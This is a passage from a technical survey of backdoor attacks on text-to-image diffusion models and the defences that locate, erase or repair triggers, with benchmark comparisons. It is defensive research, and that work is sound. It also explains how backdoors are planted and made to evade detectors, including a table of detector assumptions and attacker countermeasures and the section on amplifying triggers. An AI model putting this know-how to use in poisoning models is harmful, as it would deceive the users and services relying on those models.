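This search needs five extra images. Wang and colleagues measured an average search time of 39 seconds on an RTX 3080. That card takes about as long to generate three images, so many of their searches must have been shorter.

If neither half reproduces the original image, the software treats the prompt as a false alarm, so the search also serves as a second check on the detector. The search reached an F1 of 0.86 on 1,000 triggered and 1,000 benign prompts. Comparing images with DINOv2, another image encoder, worked less well at every threshold.

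The search fails when the trigger has more than one token. For example, the EvilEdit trigger "beautiful cat" makes the prompt "a photo with beautiful cat on the grass" produce a zebra. The first half of the prompt, "a photo with beautiful", doesn't mention a cat, and the second half, "cat on the grass", produces a real one. Neither half produces an image similar enough to the zebra, so the software classifies a real attack as a false alarm.

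If the first split kept the two trigger words together, the search would still fail later, because it continues until it reaches a single token and so must separate them. Stopping at two tokens would help only if the earlier splits kept the pair together, which they do in four of the seven positions an adjacent pair can occupy in an eight-token prompt. The defender would also have to know that the trigger had two tokens.

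This probably explains the results of Xu and colleagues, who compared the binary search with the words that GrainPS flags during detection.

| Attack | Binary search F1 (%) | GrainPS F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 79.1 | 96.7 |
| VillanDiffusion | 91.1 | 93.1 |
| Personalization | 9.4 | 87.5 |
| EvilEdit | 0.0 | 83.6 |

The binary search can also fail on Personalization and EvilEdit because they change only one object. A fragment that contains the whole trigger leaves out the rest of the scene, so its image may differ too much from the original to pass the threshold.

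### Changing one word at a time

To keep the words of a trigger together, a defender can change one word of the prompt at a time and leave the rest in place. If the backdoor needs both "beautiful" and "cat", changing either word switches it off, so the defender can tell that both matter.

NaviT2I already masks each token to calculate its detection score, so the words with the highest values are the likely trigger.

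NDDL replaces words instead of masking them. Its substitutes are words with little meaning of their own, but even these can affect the image. Li and colleagues therefore try each substitute on benign prompts first and keep only those that barely change NDDL's anomaly score. For each word i in a flagged prompt p, they then calculate

C_i = S(p) − median of S(p with word i replaced by v)

where S is the anomaly score and the median is over the substitutes v. NDDL marks the word as part of the trigger if C_i exceeds a threshold.

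Suppose a prompt scores 2.4, and replacing "latte" with three substitutes gives 0.8, 0.9 and 2.2. The median is 0.9, so C_i is 1.5. The third substitute hardly lowered the score, perhaps because it disturbed the model in some other way. The median limits its influence, whereas with the mean, C_i would have been 1.1.

Li and colleagues measured exact recovery, the share of triggered prompts in which a method identified every trigger token.

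| Trigger | Attack | T2IShield (%) | NaviT2I (%) | NDDL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | BadT2I | 86.8 | 96.8 | 98.8 |
| "cool car" | MasqLoRA | 81.3 | 96.8 | 98.5 |
| Look-alike character | Rickrolling | 89.2 | 93.3 | 96.0 |
| "I like this photo." | BadT2I | 73.8 | 81.5 | 89.2 |

All three methods did worst on the sentence trigger. A method succeeds there only if it identifies every word, and some of the words may contribute too little to stand out. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 with Rickrolling, exact recovery fell to 87.5% for NDDL and 75.5% for NaviT2I.

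The figures for T2IShield are hard to reconcile with its published algorithm. With the trigger length set to one, the binary search returns a single token, so it cannot identify both words of "cool car" or a whole sentence. Li and colleagues must have used a different version or setting, so NDDL's lead over T2IShield is hard to interpret. They also do not say whether exact recovery counts wrongly marked extra words as errors. If it does not, a method could score 100% by marking every word.

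NDDL's replacements take a lot of computation because its score depends on steps 16 to 30. For a ten-word prompt, with an assumed five substitutes for each word, NDDL needs 50 runs of 30 steps, as much work as generating 30 full images. NaviT2I would need eleven steps for the same prompt, one for the original and one for each of the ten versions with a word masked.

Changing one word at a time may miss a trigger that appears twice in a prompt, because removing one copy leaves the other active. With IBA, almost any word could appear to be part of the trigger.

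### Erasing a known trigger

A defender who knows the trigger can edit the model so that the trigger no longer has any effect. Wang and colleagues tested two existing methods for erasing concepts such as an artist's style. Both make the model treat the trigger as an empty prompt. ReFACT edits the text encoder, while Unified Concept Editing (UCE) edits the cross-attention layers.

Wang and colleagues used 16 triggers, half from Rickrolling and half from VillanDiffusion, with 100 prompts each. They also measured how closely each repaired image resembled the image from the same prompt without its trigger.

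| Model | Attack success rate | Similarity to the benign image | Time per sample (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not repaired | 0.97 | 0.52 | – |
| Repaired with UCE | 0.20 | 0.53 | 5.4 |
| Repaired with ReFACT | 0.01 | 0.85 | 62.8 |

UCE's effect varied sharply by trigger, which its average does not show. It had no effect on "coffee", "mignneko" and "kitty", which still worked every time, but it stopped most of the others almost completely. Even when it stopped the target from appearing, it usually did not restore the picture the user had asked for. Wang and colleagues suggest that meaningless triggers are easier to isolate in the text encoder than in the cross-attention layers.

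These results assume that the defender has found the right word. If the defender wrongly identified "beach" as the trigger, the same edit would damage the model's ability to draw beaches.

Backdoor Sentinel describes two more methods that require knowing the trigger in advance. Spatial attention unlearning compares the model's attention on a clean prompt and a triggered one, then retrains the model to remove the trigger's effect. The other method, SKD-CAG, uses distillation, in which one model (the student) is trained to imitate another (the teacher). The teacher is the backdoored model given a clean prompt, and the student is given the same prompt with the trigger added. Training brings the student's predicted noise and cross-attention maps closer to the teacher's.

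This arrangement doesn't need a clean model, because the backdoored model behaves normally without the trigger. Elijah repairs models with noise triggers in much the same way. But the defender has to know the trigger to build the pair of prompts.

### Repairing a model from one flagged prompt

Backdoor Sentinel's repair method, TNC-Detox, requires a triggered prompt but not the trigger's location. A language model writes 100 longer versions of the flagged prompt by adding scenes, objects or styles before or after the original text. Every version still contains the trigger because the original words stay intact.

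For each version c, the suspect model generates one image and a reference model generates another. If the backdoor turns dogs into zebras, the suspect model draws a zebra and the reference model draws a dog. The software adds noise to both images and fine-tunes the suspect model to minimise

L = ‖ε_θ(x_ref,t, t, c) − ε‖² + λ · cos(ε_θ(x_ref,t, t, c), ε_θ(x_poison,t, t, c))

where x_ref,t and x_poison,t are the noisy versions of the reference model's and the suspect model's images, and ε is the noise added to the reference image. The first term teaches the model to recover the dog from a prompt that contains the trigger. The second pushes the model's predictions for the two images apart, to break up the path that leads to the zebra. It can also harm image quality, so its weight λ is only 0.1.

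The training uses only the part of the run where the detector found anomalies, which was the first 20% for the two BadT2I attacks and the first 60% for EvilEdit and Personalization. A repair with 50 updates took about three minutes on an A100.

The table compares the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The last column is the average FID on clean prompts, measured against images from a clean reference model.

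| Method | BadT2I, character: ASR (%) | BadT2I, sentence: ASR (%) | EvilEdit: ASR (%) | Personalization: ASR (%) | FID on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 100.0 | 100.0 | 46.8 | 92.9 | 42.9 |
| ReFACT | 0.5 | 74.5 | 37.3 | 81.7 | 43.0 |
| UCE | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 91.4 | 90.2 |
| TNC-Detox | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 42.4 |

ReFACT removed the single-character trigger but left the longer ones largely effective, so its near-perfect result in the T2IShield test does not extend to phrases. UCE stopped three of the four attacks but severely damaged images from ordinary prompts. It also failed to restore the original object on EvilEdit. After UCE mapped "beautiful dog" to an empty prompt, the model no longer drew a zebra, but it had no instruction to draw a dog. TNC-Detox avoids this problem because the reference images show what the model should have drawn.

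Both the second loss term and the restricted range of steps helped lower the ASR. The average ASR was 1.5% with the full method, 39.2% with only the first term, and 29.7% with both terms but training spread over all the steps. On the BadT2I sentence trigger, more training could make up for the wider range: 200 updates over all steps reduced the ASR to 0.3%, but FID on clean prompts rose to 50.6, compared with 46.6 for the standard repair.

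The repair depends on a reference model that handles the flagged prompt normally, which the defender can check by looking at a few of its images. Wang and colleagues used the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, even when they repaired a Stable Diffusion XL model. But they intend the method for companies that want to keep their fine-tuned models' special abilities, and FID against a clean reference model does not measure whether those abilities survive, because a repair that only made the suspect model more like the reference would also improve the score. On Personalization, FID on clean prompts improved from 54.8 to 35.1.

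One flagged prompt also doesn't reveal how many backdoors the model contains. After the repair, Wang and colleagues put up to five trigger tokens in the same prompt, and at most about 0.1% of prompts produced the target. The repair therefore holds when a prompt contains more trigger tokens, but a second backdoor with a different trigger and target could remain.

### Damage beyond the trigger

A repair aimed at the trigger may leave other changes in the model. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* reports that poisoning a text encoder also distorts the meaning of prompts that contain no trigger. The distortion is centred on the target and spreads to related concepts. For example, if a Rickrolling backdoor targeted a picture of a dog, the meaning of prompts about other animals might also change slightly. An ASR of zero after editing would not rule out this damage.

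In *PEPPER*, Chew and colleagues report that a backdoor can also affect tokens close to the trigger in the embedding space. Their earlier defence of replacing words with synonyms may therefore fail when a synonym is too close to the trigger. PEPPER instead rewrites the prompt as a caption that is distant in meaning but should produce a similar picture, and adds unobtrusive details. It doesn't require knowledge of the trigger or access to the model's weights, and it works best against attacks on the text encoder. But it leaves the model unchanged, so any service using the model has to keep rewriting every prompt.

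## Attacks designed to avoid detection

Most of the detection scores so far come from attacks that were not designed to evade the detector being tested. An attacker who has read a detector's paper can work out what the detector assumes about triggered prompts and build a backdoor that violates that assumption. Researchers call this an adaptive attack.

| Defence | What it assumes | What an attacker could change |
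|---|---|---|
| FTT and CDA | A trigger makes the words' attention maps look alike | Put several objects in the target |
| UFID | Triggered images stay alike when the wording changes | Use a trigger that extra words switch off |
| NaviT2I | One word affects the model far more than the others | Make the trigger depend on many words equally |
| DAA | A trigger slows the change in the EOS token's map | Leave the EOS token out when planting the backdoor |
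| SET | Triggered prompts respond differently to attention scaling | Keep that response normal |
| NDDL | A trigger disturbs the normal course of generation | Reach the target by a normal course |
| TERD | The trigger differs from ordinary noise | Use a noise-like trigger |

How much a test shows about adaptive attacks depends on who ran it. If the designers of a new attack test it against older detectors and it evades them, the test has exposed a weakness in those detectors. If they catch it, an attack designed specifically to evade them might still succeed. A detector's own developers can also try to evade it, but they have little reason to keep trying until they succeed. The best evidence of robustness would be an independent group's serious but unsuccessful attempt to evade the detector.

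### IBA against the older detectors

Zhang and colleagues designed IBA to remove the two signs that detectors relied on at the time: attention maps that resemble one another, and images that stay the same when the wording changes. IBA succeeded on 97.5% of triggered prompts. FTT flagged 3.0% of them and CDA 0.5%, compared with 9.6% and 6.3% of prompts on an unmodified model. UFID also flagged IBA prompts less often than ordinary ones.

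Rates this low suggest that IBA overcorrected. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, who developed SET, CDA had an AUROC of 5.5% on IBA, so it nearly always scored the benign prompt as more suspicious than the triggered one. Reversing the scores would have made CDA an excellent detector in that comparison, but in the DAA benchmark it already tended to score IBA's triggered prompts as more suspicious.

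IBA's evasion also seems to depend on the target. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) retested IBA with a target that contained a single object. FTT then flagged 99.0% of triggered prompts and CDA flagged 93.5%. FTT's figure means little, because its 54% accuracy on a balanced test implies that it also flagged about nine in ten clean prompts. CDA did distinguish triggered prompts from clean ones, with 83% accuracy.

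The newer detectors had mixed results on IBA. In SET's own comparison, SET did well, but NaviT2I's AUROC was 54.9%, close to guessing, which is consistent with its reliance on a single outstanding word. SET's score is encouraging, but it does not show that SET can withstand an attacker who knows how it works, because IBA was designed to evade T2IShield and UFID rather than SET.

### A trigger defined by meaning

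Chen and colleagues also introduced their own attack, SemBD, which is triggered by a prompt's meaning instead of a fixed wording and produces a scene with several objects. One trigger is the idea of a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard. Both "The cat in the yard chased a butterfly" and "The feline in the garden chased the butterfly" make the model draw an astronaut on horseback on Mars. SemBD succeeded on all 100 test paraphrases, none of which the researchers had used to plant the backdoor.

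The table shows the share of prompts each detector flagged on an unmodified model and the share of SemBD prompts it flagged. It also shows its accuracy on equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, for the full attack and for a version with only one object in the target.

| Detector | Flagged, unmodified model (%) | Flagged, SemBD (%) | Accuracy, SemBD (%) | Flagged, one object (%) | Accuracy, one object (%) |
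|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaviT2I | 9.8 | 12.0 | 52.5 | 34.0 | 60.2 |
| UFID | 18.7 | 20.1 | 39.5 | 15.7 | 35.5 |
| FTT | 11.4 | 25.8 | 57.0 | 100.0 | 80.4 |
| CDA | 5.4 | 2.0 | 48.5 | 98.0 | 88.0 |

None of the four detectors did much better than guessing on the full attack. FTT and CDA caught nearly all the prompts in the one-object version, so they can detect a trigger defined by meaning, but they missed the full attack because its target mixes different objects. UFID failed on both versions. If the backdoor had stayed active when UFID added unrelated phrases, the one-object images would have looked alike, so the phrases probably deactivated the backdoor, as they do with IBA.

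Another experiment by Chen and colleagues helps explain why NaviT2I failed. They wrote prompts that left out one part of the trigger's meaning and counted how often the target still appeared in Stable Diffusion 1.5. It appeared for 7.0% of prompts without the subject, 14.5% without the action, 3.0% without the object and 17.8% without the scene. The backdoor therefore depends on several words at once, so no single word should stand out.

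These results were fairly stable when Chen and colleagues planted the backdoor with six different random seeds. NaviT2I flagged between 11.0% and 19.5% of triggered prompts, and FTT flagged between 12.0% and 36.4%. Further training on clean data did not remove SemBD, whose success rate stayed above 90%. Deleting half the weights disabled it but made the images much worse, doubling FID from 23.8 to 47.5.

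SemBD is the clearest case of an independent attack on a published detector. Its designers did not help develop NaviT2I, and they chose a trigger that would be hard to find by analyzing the prompt word by word. IBA was not independent of T2IShield, because the same research group developed both. Chen and colleagues did not test DAA, SET or NDDL, so it is unclear how well those detectors would withstand a determined outside attacker.

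### Tests by the detectors' own developers

Wang and colleagues tested DAA against a version of EvilEdit that leaves the EOS token out of the edit. When they calculated AUROC, they counted only triggered prompts that produced the target.

| Attack | ASR (%) | DAA-I AUROC (%) | DAA-S AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvilEdit | 80.00 | 78.55 | 85.95 |
| Modified EvilEdit | 56.00 | 74.25 | 82.83 |

The modification made the attack a little harder to detect but much less likely to work. To succeed, a triggered prompt must both produce the target and pass the detector. For the modified attack to do this as often as the original, DAA would have to miss successful prompts 80/56 = 1.43 times as often, for example 43% of them instead of 30%. A fall of three or four points in AUROC is unlikely to have so large an effect, so the modification probably left the attacker worse off. The modification did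 not harm ordinary images, whose FID was 18.6, compared with 18.8 for the original attack.

A detector that withstands one modified attack may still fail against others. This test was also mild because DAA already detected EvilEdit poorly, so its performance had less room to fall than on Rickrolling or VillanDiffusion, which it detects almost perfectly in the same benchmark. EvilEdit also plants its backdoor in a single calculation, without adjusting to the detector's response. An attack that trains the model could optimize directly for normal-looking scores, as IBA did with the similarity of attention maps.

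Zhai and colleagues made more attempts to evade NaviT2I, starting with the sentence "I like this photo." as a trigger. It was harder to detect than a single invisible character and worked every time, but the model also produced the target for 7% of benign prompts, which could expose the backdoor. This never happened with the single character.

Zhai and colleagues then tried a style of writing as the trigger, using prompts that imitated the Bible. The attack succeeded on only 28.5% of triggered prompts and produced the target for 16.3% of benign ones. They considered it a failed attack and gave no detection score. They suggested that the U-Net's cross-attention may be too simple to pick up such subtle features of text. SemBD counts against this explanation, because it changes only the cross-attention layers and its backdoor still responds to a prompt's meaning.

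Zhai and colleagues did not try sentence structure as a trigger because suitable sentences are rare in collections of captioned images. IBA uses this kind of trigger and alters the text encoder to avoid the supposed limits of the U-Net. Zhai and colleagues also designed an attack to keep the signal NaviT2I measures consistent, and they report that the detector still worked. This is a more demanding test than a longer trigger because it targets the measurement itself. However, SemBD later evaded NaviT2I by other means.

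There is less evidence for SET and NDDL. According to the SET paper's introduction, SET beats other detectors in adaptive settings, but the paper reports no experiment with an attack designed to evade SET. The paper's theorem also assumes a difference in sensitivity that an attacker might be able to remove. Li and colleagues conclude that NDDL is effective against diverse attacks, but that conclusion does not cover attacks that try to imitate normal generation.

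### Noise triggers and backdoor amplification

*A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* also tests two ways to evade PureDiffusion, a method that reconstructs noise triggers. Backdoors with three targets weakened its image test, and noise-like triggers weakened its trigger test, but using the tests together remained effective against both strategies.

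However, an attacker could combine several targets with a noise-like trigger. The image test alone detected 52.5% of the backdoored models with several targets, and the trigger test alone detected 23.7% of those with noise-like triggers. If each test kept that detection rate and the two failed independently, PureDiffusion would detect about 64% of models that used both strategies. TERD examines only the recovered trigger, so a noise-like trigger alone may evade it.

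An attacker can also make a trigger harder to reconstruct by poisoning less of the training data. Truong and Le found that Elijah and TERD performed poorly when about 10% of the data was poisoned. Mo and colleagues reported no errors for TERD when 2% was poisoned, but they used different triggers. Poisoning less data usually also makes the backdoor less reliable.

An attacker can regain that reliability by running trigger inversion on their own trigger, a technique Truong and Le call backdoor amplification. In nearly half of their test cases, the trigger that PureDiffusion recovered worked more often than the planted one. The original trigger worked about 90% of the time after 100 passes through the training data. The improved trigger matched that after five passes and worked every time after 20. It also looks distorted, so a person is less likely to recognise it.

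Truong and Le judged amplification mainly by attack success, so it is unclear whether backdoors planted with so little training are also harder to detect. If they are, attackers could avoid detection by training less, then improve the trigger to recover the lost attack success.

### Whether evasion weakens the attack

Wang and colleagues argue, based on their test of DAA, that it is difficult for an attack to be both effective and hard to detect. The failure of Zhai and colleagues' style trigger also suggests this. But both results come from defenders, who had no need to make the attack work. The researchers who developed IBA and SemBD had that incentive, and they reported success rates of 97.5% and 100%. SemBD also did not noticeably harm ordinary images, with an FID of 23.8 compared with 24.5 for the unmodified model.

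Evasion may still have drawbacks that these success rates do not show. When Chen and colleagues tested IBA, it succeeded on only 66.2% of triggered prompts and raised FID on ordinary prompts from 24.5 to 48.7, whereas Zhang and colleagues had measured a rise from 19.1 to only 20.8. Either IBA is less dependable than its designers found, or the retest did not reproduce it well.

FTT and CDA detect SemBD if its target is a single object, which limits the attacker's choice of target. The backdoor can also activate on prompts that only resemble the trigger. On Stable Diffusion XL, the target appeared for 37.8% of prompts that left out the subject and 30.0% of those that left out the scene. A user who wrote such a prompt could get an unrelated picture and might report it.

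These drawbacks could discourage some attackers, but a defender cannot count on that. SemBD had a 100% success rate, and NaviT2I flagged 12% of SemBD's triggered prompts, so a service that relied on NaviT2I alone would have delivered the attacker's image for the other 88%.

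## What each defence requires, costs and achieves

No defence works in every setting, because each needs something that some defenders lack. The table lists what a defender needs to use each method and how long the method takes. A dash marks missing information.

| Method | Trigger | Model weights | Examples of known attacks | Ordinary data | Trigger or target known | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
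| FTT, CDA | Text | Yes | Yes | 3,000 prompts | No | 3.18 s, 3.21 s per prompt |
| DAA-I, DAA-S | Text | Yes | Yes | Prompts | No | 0.32 s, 0.41 s per prompt |
| GrainPS | Text | Yes | No | 1,000 captions | No | 11.8 s per prompt (separate test) |
| SET | Text | Yes | No | 1,000 prompts | No | – (30 steps per prompt) |
| NDDL | Text | Yes | No | Prompts | No | – (30 steps per prompt) |
| NaviT2I | Text | Yes | No | Prompts | No | 7–14% of the time for one image |
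| STEDF | Text | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| TNC-Detect | Text | No, but noise logs | No | 500 prompts | No | – (up to 30 steps per prompt) |
| UFID | Text or noise | No | No | 20 prompts | No | 47.22 s per prompt (15 images) |
| Textual perturbation | Text | No | To choose settings | None | No | – |
| PEPPER | Text | No | No | None | No | – |
| AMDET | Text, in the encoder | Yes | No | 4,000 prompts, trusted encoder | No | 336 s per model |
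| Elijah | Noise | Yes | Optional | Clean models | No | – |
| TERD | Noise | Yes | No | Clean models | No | 11–24 min per model |
| Extended PureDiffusion | Noise | Yes | Must assume an attack method | Noise schedule or a planted trigger | No | 40 s per model |
| Diff-Cleanse | Noise | Yes | No | None | No | – |
| DisDet | Noise | No | No | Clean noise | No | – |
| ReFACT, UCE (repair) | Text | Yes | No | None | Trigger | 62.8 s, 5.4 s per sample |
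| TNC-Detox (repair) | Text | Yes | No | Reference model | One triggered prompt | 3 min per repair |

Almost all the detectors work without knowledge of the trigger or target, while the repairs for text triggers need at least one triggered prompt. The detectors differ more in whether they need examples of known attacks. SET's entry in that column understates what it needs, because its developers appear to have chosen its settings using its results on triggered prompts.

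### Running times

Wang and colleagues, who developed DAA, timed five detectors on 100 prompts with an RTX 4090 graphics card. They treat the cost of checking a prompt as roughly

U × V × T_step + T_detect

where U is the number of images the detector generates, V the number of denoising steps for each, T_step the time for one step and T_detect the time for the detector's own calculations. A step takes about 0.064 seconds on this card, so the number of steps accounts for nearly all of the total.

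| Detector | Images × steps | Own calculations (ms) | Total (s) | Added to a prompt that passes (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTT | 1 × 50 | 0.09 | 3.18 | Under 0.001 |
| CDA | 1 × 50 | 12.59 | 3.21 | 0.01 |
| DAA-I | 1 × 5 | 0.27 | 0.32 | Under 0.001 |
| DAA-S | 1 × 6 | 39.06 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| UFID | 15 × 50 | 101.70 | 47.22 | 44.0 |

The figures in the last column apply if the service continues from the same latent once a prompt passes. For prompts that pass, FTT adds as little time as DAA-I, so DAA's tenfold advantage in total time applies only to prompts that the service blocks.

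The time UFID adds also depends on how many images it generates per prompt. Wang and colleagues used 15, but with the default of five, UFID would add about 13 seconds instead of 44.

The same step time gives rough estimates for methods without published timings. SET discards five of its six short runs, or 25 steps, which would add about 1.6 seconds. NDDL and TNC-Detect take their measurements from the run that produces the image, so they should add little time beyond their own calculations. Zhai and colleagues report that NaviT2I takes 7% to 14% as long as generating an image, or 0.2 to 0.4 seconds on this card. The time probably varies with prompt length, because NaviT2I runs an extra step for every content word.

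At these speeds, generating a million images one at a time takes 37 days on a single card. NaviT2I would add three to five days, SET about 18 days, and UFID with 15 images about 510 days. A large service could accept the extra time for NaviT2I or SET, but probably not for UFID.

### The same detector, different scores

The papers that introduced DAA, SET and NDDL each compare several detectors, and some detectors and attacks appear in all three. The AUROCs they report for the same detector and attack often differ by more than the gap between a good detector and a useless one.

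| Detector | Attack | DAA benchmark (%) | SET comparison (%) | NDDL comparison (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield (FTT) | Rickrolling | 100.0 | 99.9 | 86.1 |
| T2IShield (CDA) | BadT2I | 50.3 | 99.8 | 84.6 |
| T2IShield (CDA) | EvilEdit | 64.5 | 45.0 | 85.8 |
| T2IShield (CDA) | IBA | 81.5 | 5.5 | – |
| UFID | Rickrolling | 98.3 | 37.4 | 61.7 |
| UFID | BadT2I | 70.1 | 28.7 | 71.4 |
| NaviT2I | Rickrolling | – | 99.9 | 89.1 |
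| NaviT2I | EvilEdit | – | 70.8 | 95.5 |

The NDDL comparison gives one score for T2IShield without specifying FTT or CDA, so its figures may not be for the detector named in the row. Several other differences between the tests could also explain the conflicts.

The DAA benchmark uses the object version of the BadT2I attack, while Li and colleagues, who developed SET, probably used the patch or style version. This difference may partly explain why CDA's score rises from 50.3% to 99.8%, but it doesn't show what CDA detected. CDA looks for attention maps that resemble one another, and a patch in the corner should leave most of the maps unchanged. Lin and colleagues plotted the maps for backdoored models in their benchmark, BackdoorDM, and saw this resemblance clearly only where the trigger produced one fixed image.

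Unlike the DAA benchmark, the SET comparison uses random captions as benign prompts, so for EvilEdit only the triggered prompts had to mention a cat. This mismatch can help or hurt a detector that responds to the subject. If captions about cats produce more varied attention maps than other captions, FTT will rate them as less suspicious with or without a trigger. FTT's lower AUROC on EvilEdit in the SET comparison (36.3%, against 57.1% in the DAA benchmark) is consistent with this.

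Benign prompts may also explain the conflicting results on IBA, whose trigger is word order. Li and colleagues explain how they built the prompts for the other four attacks but not for IBA. If the triggered sentences were longer or more complicated than the random captions, the detectors may have responded to that difference.

**Failed attacks.** A triggered prompt that does not produce the target may look ordinary inside the model too. Suppose that a share s of the triggered prompts succeed, that the detector has an AUROC of A on those, and that it can only guess on the rest. Its measured AUROC is then

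s · A + (1 − s) · 0.5

Wang and colleagues removed failed attacks before scoring the detectors. The SET and NDDL papers do not mention this step. Its effect could be large for EvilEdit, which succeeded on 61.1% of prompts in BackdoorDM when GPT-4o judged the images and on 37.1% when an image classifier did. At these success rates, a detector with an AUROC of 95.5% on successful attacks would score 77.8% and 66.9% if failed attacks were included and it detected them no better than chance. NaviT2I's 70.8% in the SET comparison falls between these values, so failed attacks alone could explain the difference between 70.8% and 95.5%, provided that EvilEdit nearly always worked in the NDDL comparison.

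Failed attacks cannot explain why CDA's scores on BadT2I conflict. Wang and colleagues removed failed attacks, which should have raised CDA's score, but they report the lower score. Failed attacks also cannot explain UFID's scores on Rickrolling. Rickrolling succeeded on 96.8% of prompts in BackdoorDM, so leaving in the other 3.2% would lower an AUROC of 98.3% by less than two points.

**Thresholds.** Differences in how thresholds were fitted cannot explain why the DAA and SET papers report different AUROCs. They may explain some of the NDDL figures if Li and colleagues, who developed NDDL, calculated AUROC from yes-or-no decisions. On a balanced test, AUROC calculated this way equals accuracy, and in their main comparison the two never differ by more than 1.1 points for any detector or attack.

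The SET comparison supports this explanation. On Rickrolling, it reports an AUROC of 99.9% for both NaviT2I and FTT, with accuracies of 88.2% and 85.7% respectively. The AUROCs in the NDDL comparison, 89.1% and 86.1%, are close to those accuracies, but they should be identical if this explanation accounted for the whole difference. On EvilEdit, the explanation makes the conflict worse, because an AUROC calculated from decisions usually understates the real one, and NaviT2I's 95.5% in the NDDL comparison is already the higher figure.

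None of these causes explains the gap between UFID's scores of 98.3% and 37.4% on Rickrolling. The DAA benchmark uses fifteen images, which give 105 pairs to compare, while UFID's default of five gives ten, so the benchmark's similarity score should be steadier. But a noisier score would pull the AUROC towards 50%, not below it. The target sentence may matter more, because pictures generated from a short target such as "a cat" could vary more than those from a detailed benign caption. The SET paper does not give its Rickrolling target, so this is a guess.

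Both the scores and the ranking of the detectors change between evaluations. On BadT2I, DAA-S beats CDA in the DAA benchmark (61.3% against 50.3%) but trails it in the SET comparison (97.3% against 99.8%). To choose between them, a defender would have to know which version of the attack to expect.

### When the score points the wrong way

In the SET comparison, CDA's AUROC on IBA is 5.5%. A detector with no signal would score 50%, so CDA's signal is reversed. UFID's signal on IBA is also reversed, with an AUROC of 13.7%.

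Accuracy does not show whether a detector's scores carry no information or rank clean prompts as more suspicious than backdoored ones. On IBA, CDA's accuracy was 49.2% and UFID's was 50.0%, about what guessing would give. A detector that passes every prompt also has an accuracy of 50% on a balanced test, whichever problem its scores have.

Reversing CDA's scores would raise its AUROC on IBA to 94.5% but lower its AUROC on Rickrolling from 99.9% to 0.1%. A defender who does not know the attack could instead flag scores that are either unusually low or unusually high. This would catch both attacks if the benign scores lie between them, but the tolerable false alarms would have to be divided between the two ends. The defender would also need to set a new threshold for each end, which could be done using ordinary prompts.

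### What BackdoorDM standardises

BackdoorDM removes some of the differences that make these papers hard to compare. It runs nine attacks with shared data and settings, and groups them by whether the backdoor produces one fixed image, pastes in a patch, replaces an object, adds an object or changes the style. All the attacks that replace an object turn a dog into a cat.

The benchmark also scores most text attacks the same way. GPT-4o, which can read images, receives the picture and the prompt and answers yes-or-no questions. If an attack replaces dogs with cats and the prompt is "a dog on a sofa by a window", GPT-4o would check for a cat to measure the attack success rate. It would also check for the sofa and the window to measure the preservation rate, which is the share of such details that survive. Lin and colleagues also report success as measured by an image classifier.

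| Attack | Success, GPT-4o (%) | Success, classifier (%) | Rest of prompt preserved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 96.8 | 95.4 | 5.5 |
| Personalization (Textual Inversion) | 88.7 | 76.3 | 30.3 |
| EvilEdit | 61.1 | 37.1 | 85.3 |
| Personalization (DreamBooth) | 51.3 | 43.3 | 60.2 |
| BadT2I (object version) | 40.3 | 24.8 | 82.2 |

The preservation rate measures the difference between replacing the whole image and replacing one object. Rickrolling keeps almost nothing else from the prompt, while EvilEdit and BadT2I, the attacks on which FTT and CDA failed in the DAA benchmark, keep more than four-fifths of it. The gap between the two judges also matters for detection tests, because researchers who use different judges to remove failed attacks will keep different sets of prompts.

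BackdoorDM tests two defences against text triggers, T2IShield and the textual perturbations of Chew and colleagues, by measuring how each changes the model's output. T2IShield's repair reduced the success rate of all five attacks in the table to zero. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary prompts from between 71% and 84% to zero, so the repaired models no longer drew what users asked for. In T2IShield's original tests, one of its two editing methods largely restored the intended picture. Scores of exactly zero for every attack may therefore reflect a fault in the setup rather than a weakness in the method.

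Textual perturbation did poorly when Lin and colleagues used synonyms against every attack. Rickrolling's success rate rose to 100%, although Chew and colleagues had reduced it to zero with settings chosen for that attack. EvilEdit's success rate fell only from 61.1% to 45.0%, and BadT2I's doubled to 83.3% for no obvious reason. Lin and colleagues' results are probably closer than Chew and colleagues' to what the defence would achieve against an unknown attack.

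TERD correctly classified every clean and poisoned input in the benchmark's tests of noise triggers. Elijah's repair had no measurable effect on InviBackdoor, an attack whose noise trigger is trained to be invisible.

BackdoorDM does not compare the AUROCs of prompt detectors, so it cannot settle the conflicts between the DAA, SET and NDDL papers. A comparison could settle them if it used one version of each attack, paired every triggered prompt with the same prompt without its trigger, and reported scores both with and without the failed attacks.

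### False alarms when triggers are rare

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts, 100 of which contain a trigger, and its detector catches 95% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 5% of benign ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Benign | 49,995 | 949,905 | 999,900 |

On a test with equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts, this detector would have a precision of 95%, but here only 95 of the 50,090 prompts it flags are real attacks, or about one in 527. For half the flagged prompts to be real attacks, the detector could wrongly flag only about one benign prompt in 10,500.

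AUROC averages over all false-alarm rates, so it gives little idea of whether a detector can do this. The next table shows how many triggered prompts a detector would catch if its benign and triggered scores followed bell curves of equal width.

| AUROC (%) | Caught at 5% false alarms (%) | Caught at 1% (%) | Caught at 0.01% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87.7 | 50 | 25 | 2 |
| 95.1 | 76 | 51 | 8 |
| 99.9 | 99.7 | 98 | 74 |

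The first two rows use the average AUROCs for DAA-S and SET from their own papers. The percentages are only a guide because real scores do not follow bell curves exactly, but they show how quickly a detector with a respectable AUROC stops being useful as triggers become rarer.

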